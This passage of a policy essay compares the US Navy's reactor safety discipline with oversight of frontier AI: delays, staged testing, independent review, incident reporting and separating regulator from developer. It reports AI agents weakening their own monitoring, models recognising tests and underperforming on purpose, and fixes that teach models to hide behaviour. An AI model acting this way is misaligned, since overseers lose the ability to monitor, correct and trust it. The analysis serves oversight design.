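At that speed, laws may take effect late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If progress stayed at 1.9 times its old rate, companies would make as much progress in those 18 months as they used to make in almost three years. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost immediately.

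Some people want to add an external limit on the pace of AI development. Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve future ones. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of what these measures would achieve.

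| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days for every improved model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. These figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is somewhat too low. They still suggest that a delay can hurt a company without slowing the technology much. A waiting period gives people time to test an AI model, but it makes the model safer only if they use that time well.

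Other kinds of caution carry over better. AI developers can test in steps, as Rickover's engineers did at the Idaho prototype, though their steps have so far been much larger than his 5%. They measure these steps in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training method. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's 2025 rules called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it rose fourfold and Google DeepMind's each time it rose sixfold. The project could test more often. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests leaving a wide margin between the level of ability that staff must report and the level that forces a pause.

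### When the machine is also the operator

An AI project could select and qualify the people who train and monitor its models as carefully as the Navy does its reactor operators. But an AI agent can plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so in many ways it does the operator's job as well as being the machine that people operate.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring they were under. The company did not establish why. The naval equivalent is misconduct by people rather than a fault in the reactor's machinery, which cannot choose to defeat its own gauges. Sailors on the *Hampton* invented chemistry records, and instructors at Charleston shared exam answers for years.

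The Navy's experience with dishonest people may therefore be more useful for overseeing AI agents than its experience with equipment. The Bradken case suggests that someone other than the supplier should repeat some of the tests. By the same reasoning, agents should not be able to change the records or monitoring that people use to judge them. Charleston suggests that a good exam score proves little if the candidate might have known the questions in advance.

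The naval safeguard of having several people review the same work would be much less effective if copies of one AI model did the reviewing. Several reviewers catch more flaws than one only if they make different mistakes, and copies of the same model may all miss the same flaws. A project that uses AI to check AI would need models with different training, and people to examine a sample of the work.

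A qualification board also can't qualify an AI agent in quite the way it qualifies a sailor. The board can ask a sailor to explain what would happen if he skipped a step, and his answer usually shows whether he understands. A model may give an excellent explanation that has little to do with how it will act. The model would also have to requalify whenever developers changed it or gave it new tools.

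### Learning from small failures

Naval crews report minor errors because similar causes could lead to a serious accident. Amodei wants companies to disclose serious incidents publicly, and the original FRONTIER Act would have required incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Such reports would help with ordinary failures, such as giving an agent too many permissions.

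In some respects AI is easier to study than a reactor. Developers can often repeat a failure thousands of times in slightly different conditions, while a submarine crew can't safely recreate a leak at test depth. Developers can also examine a model's internal workings.

The difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can sometimes tell testing from real use, and may do badly on purpose to hide an ability. Suppose that evaluators run *N* tests without seeing any dangerous behavior, and that the model recognizes a share *q* of them and always behaves well when it does. If the remaining tests resemble real use, the 95% upper bound on its rate of dangerous behavior is about

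3 ÷ [*N* × (1 − *q*)]

If a model passes three million tests and recognizes none of them as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is one in a million uses. If it recognizes 99% of them, only 30,000 count and the bound rises to one in 10,000. If it recognizes them all, the tests give no bound. Nobody can measure the share of tests a model recognizes very reliably, so a long clean record is much weaker evidence for a model than for a reactor.

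Unlike a replacement valve, an AI model can learn from inspection, which adds a risk to repairs. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a hasty fix for bad behavior can teach a model to deceive. If developers simply train the model until they no longer see the behavior, it may have learned only to hide it.

Early failures may also be a poor guide to later ones. Ball reports Amodei's view that studying the dangers of AI models in 2023 was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thinks newer models are capable enough to study properly. If he is right, developers can probably learn more from incidents now than they could then, but they would have to check whether the lessons still apply to each new model.

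### Would a race make care impossible?

Naval Reactors shows that a state program can be fast and careful while competing with a dangerous rival, so competition does not always rule out safety. Rickover built *Nautilus* quickly and still refused parts and crews that did not meet his standards.

Part of the explanation is that a reactor accident could have destroyed his program. An AI developer's incentives are different. For an organization that considers only its own interests, a delay is worthwhile when

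reduction in the chance of disaster × its own loss from a disaster > cost of the delay

Suppose that a delay costs a company $2 billion and reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The delay is worth $10 billion to society on average. But if the company is worth $100 billion, its owners can't lose more than that, so the delay is worth only $1 billion to them. They would do better financially to go ahead without the delay.

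Liability can narrow this gap but not close it, because a company can't pay more than it has. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls liability vital but not enough by itself. Alongside its other controls, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

Delay also hurts an AI company more than it hurt the Navy. A submarine that joined the fleet six months late was still useful for decades, while a model released six months late may already be out of date. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In September, Amodei (2026) had already warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could produce "a race to the bottom". He hopes that responsible companies can also lead others to raise their standards,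 because recruits and customers prefer responsible companies.

A state project that absorbed the leading companies would remove the domestic part of this race. Hastings-Woodhouse sees this as an advantage because the project could set one standard for pausing without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. The race with other countries would remain, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that fear of an adversary could tempt leaders to accept some risk of catastrophe.

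Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development and, because that is far longer than the American lead over China, probably an international agreement. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also believes that the technical risks can be very small with the right choices, while Mowshowitz doubts that doing the work well, with moderate caution, is enough.

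The naval record can't settle that disagreement. Rickover's methods made a workable reactor dependable. If nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model safe, even perfect discipline would mainly help a project's staff recognize this and stop.

### One secret office with a general-purpose technology

Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Naval Reactors does police itself, and its reactors have been very safe. The country can tolerate this partly because a naval reactor does only one job. The program's director can keep a ship in port, but he can't use its reactor for other purposes, such as spying on a senator.

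Frontier AI could help its owner break into computer networks, search huge amounts of private information, influence voters or run weapons. A secret office with the best models would have advantages over the rest of the government as well as over foreign rivals. Rickover was hard to remove even without such a tool, and an equally ambitious director with sole use of a powerful AI might be much harder to remove.

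Private companies already hold much of this power. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a handful of them train today's frontier models, and an elected government at least answers to voters. But the companies limit one another. A competitor or customer may find a flaw that one company has missed or hidden, and a court can enforce the law against that company. Merging the companies into one secret project would remove the competitors and most of the customers, and might make evidence harder for courts to obtain.

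Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside the design's scope but includes some protections against it. Congress would give the board its authority, the board would rule only on technical safety, and the project would have a plan for responding to an attempted power grab from inside. An inspector general with technical staff could audit the project. These protections would be weak against a determined president, who would appoint the board's members and could order a halt.

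The pending bills assume that the regulator and the developer are separate. If the government built the models itself, the Commerce Department's evaluators would be inspecting another part of the same administration. A state AI project should start by separating the regulator from the developer, as Congress did for civil nuclear power in 1974. The project could keep its models and training methods secret from foreign spies and still give its full incident reports to cleared inspectors and the relevant committees of Congress.

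The Navy also protects against misuse by dividing authority over its nuclear ships. The director of Naval Reactors decides whether a reactor is fit to use, but fleet commanders decide where the ship goes. A state AI project could copy this by letting its engineers build and test a model while other officials, under separate laws, decided what to use it for. This division would be harder to enforce than the Navy's, because an engineer can't take a submarine out alone, but one with access to a powerful model might be able to use it just by typing a request. The project would have to record every use of the model, and someone outside the project would have to keep the records.
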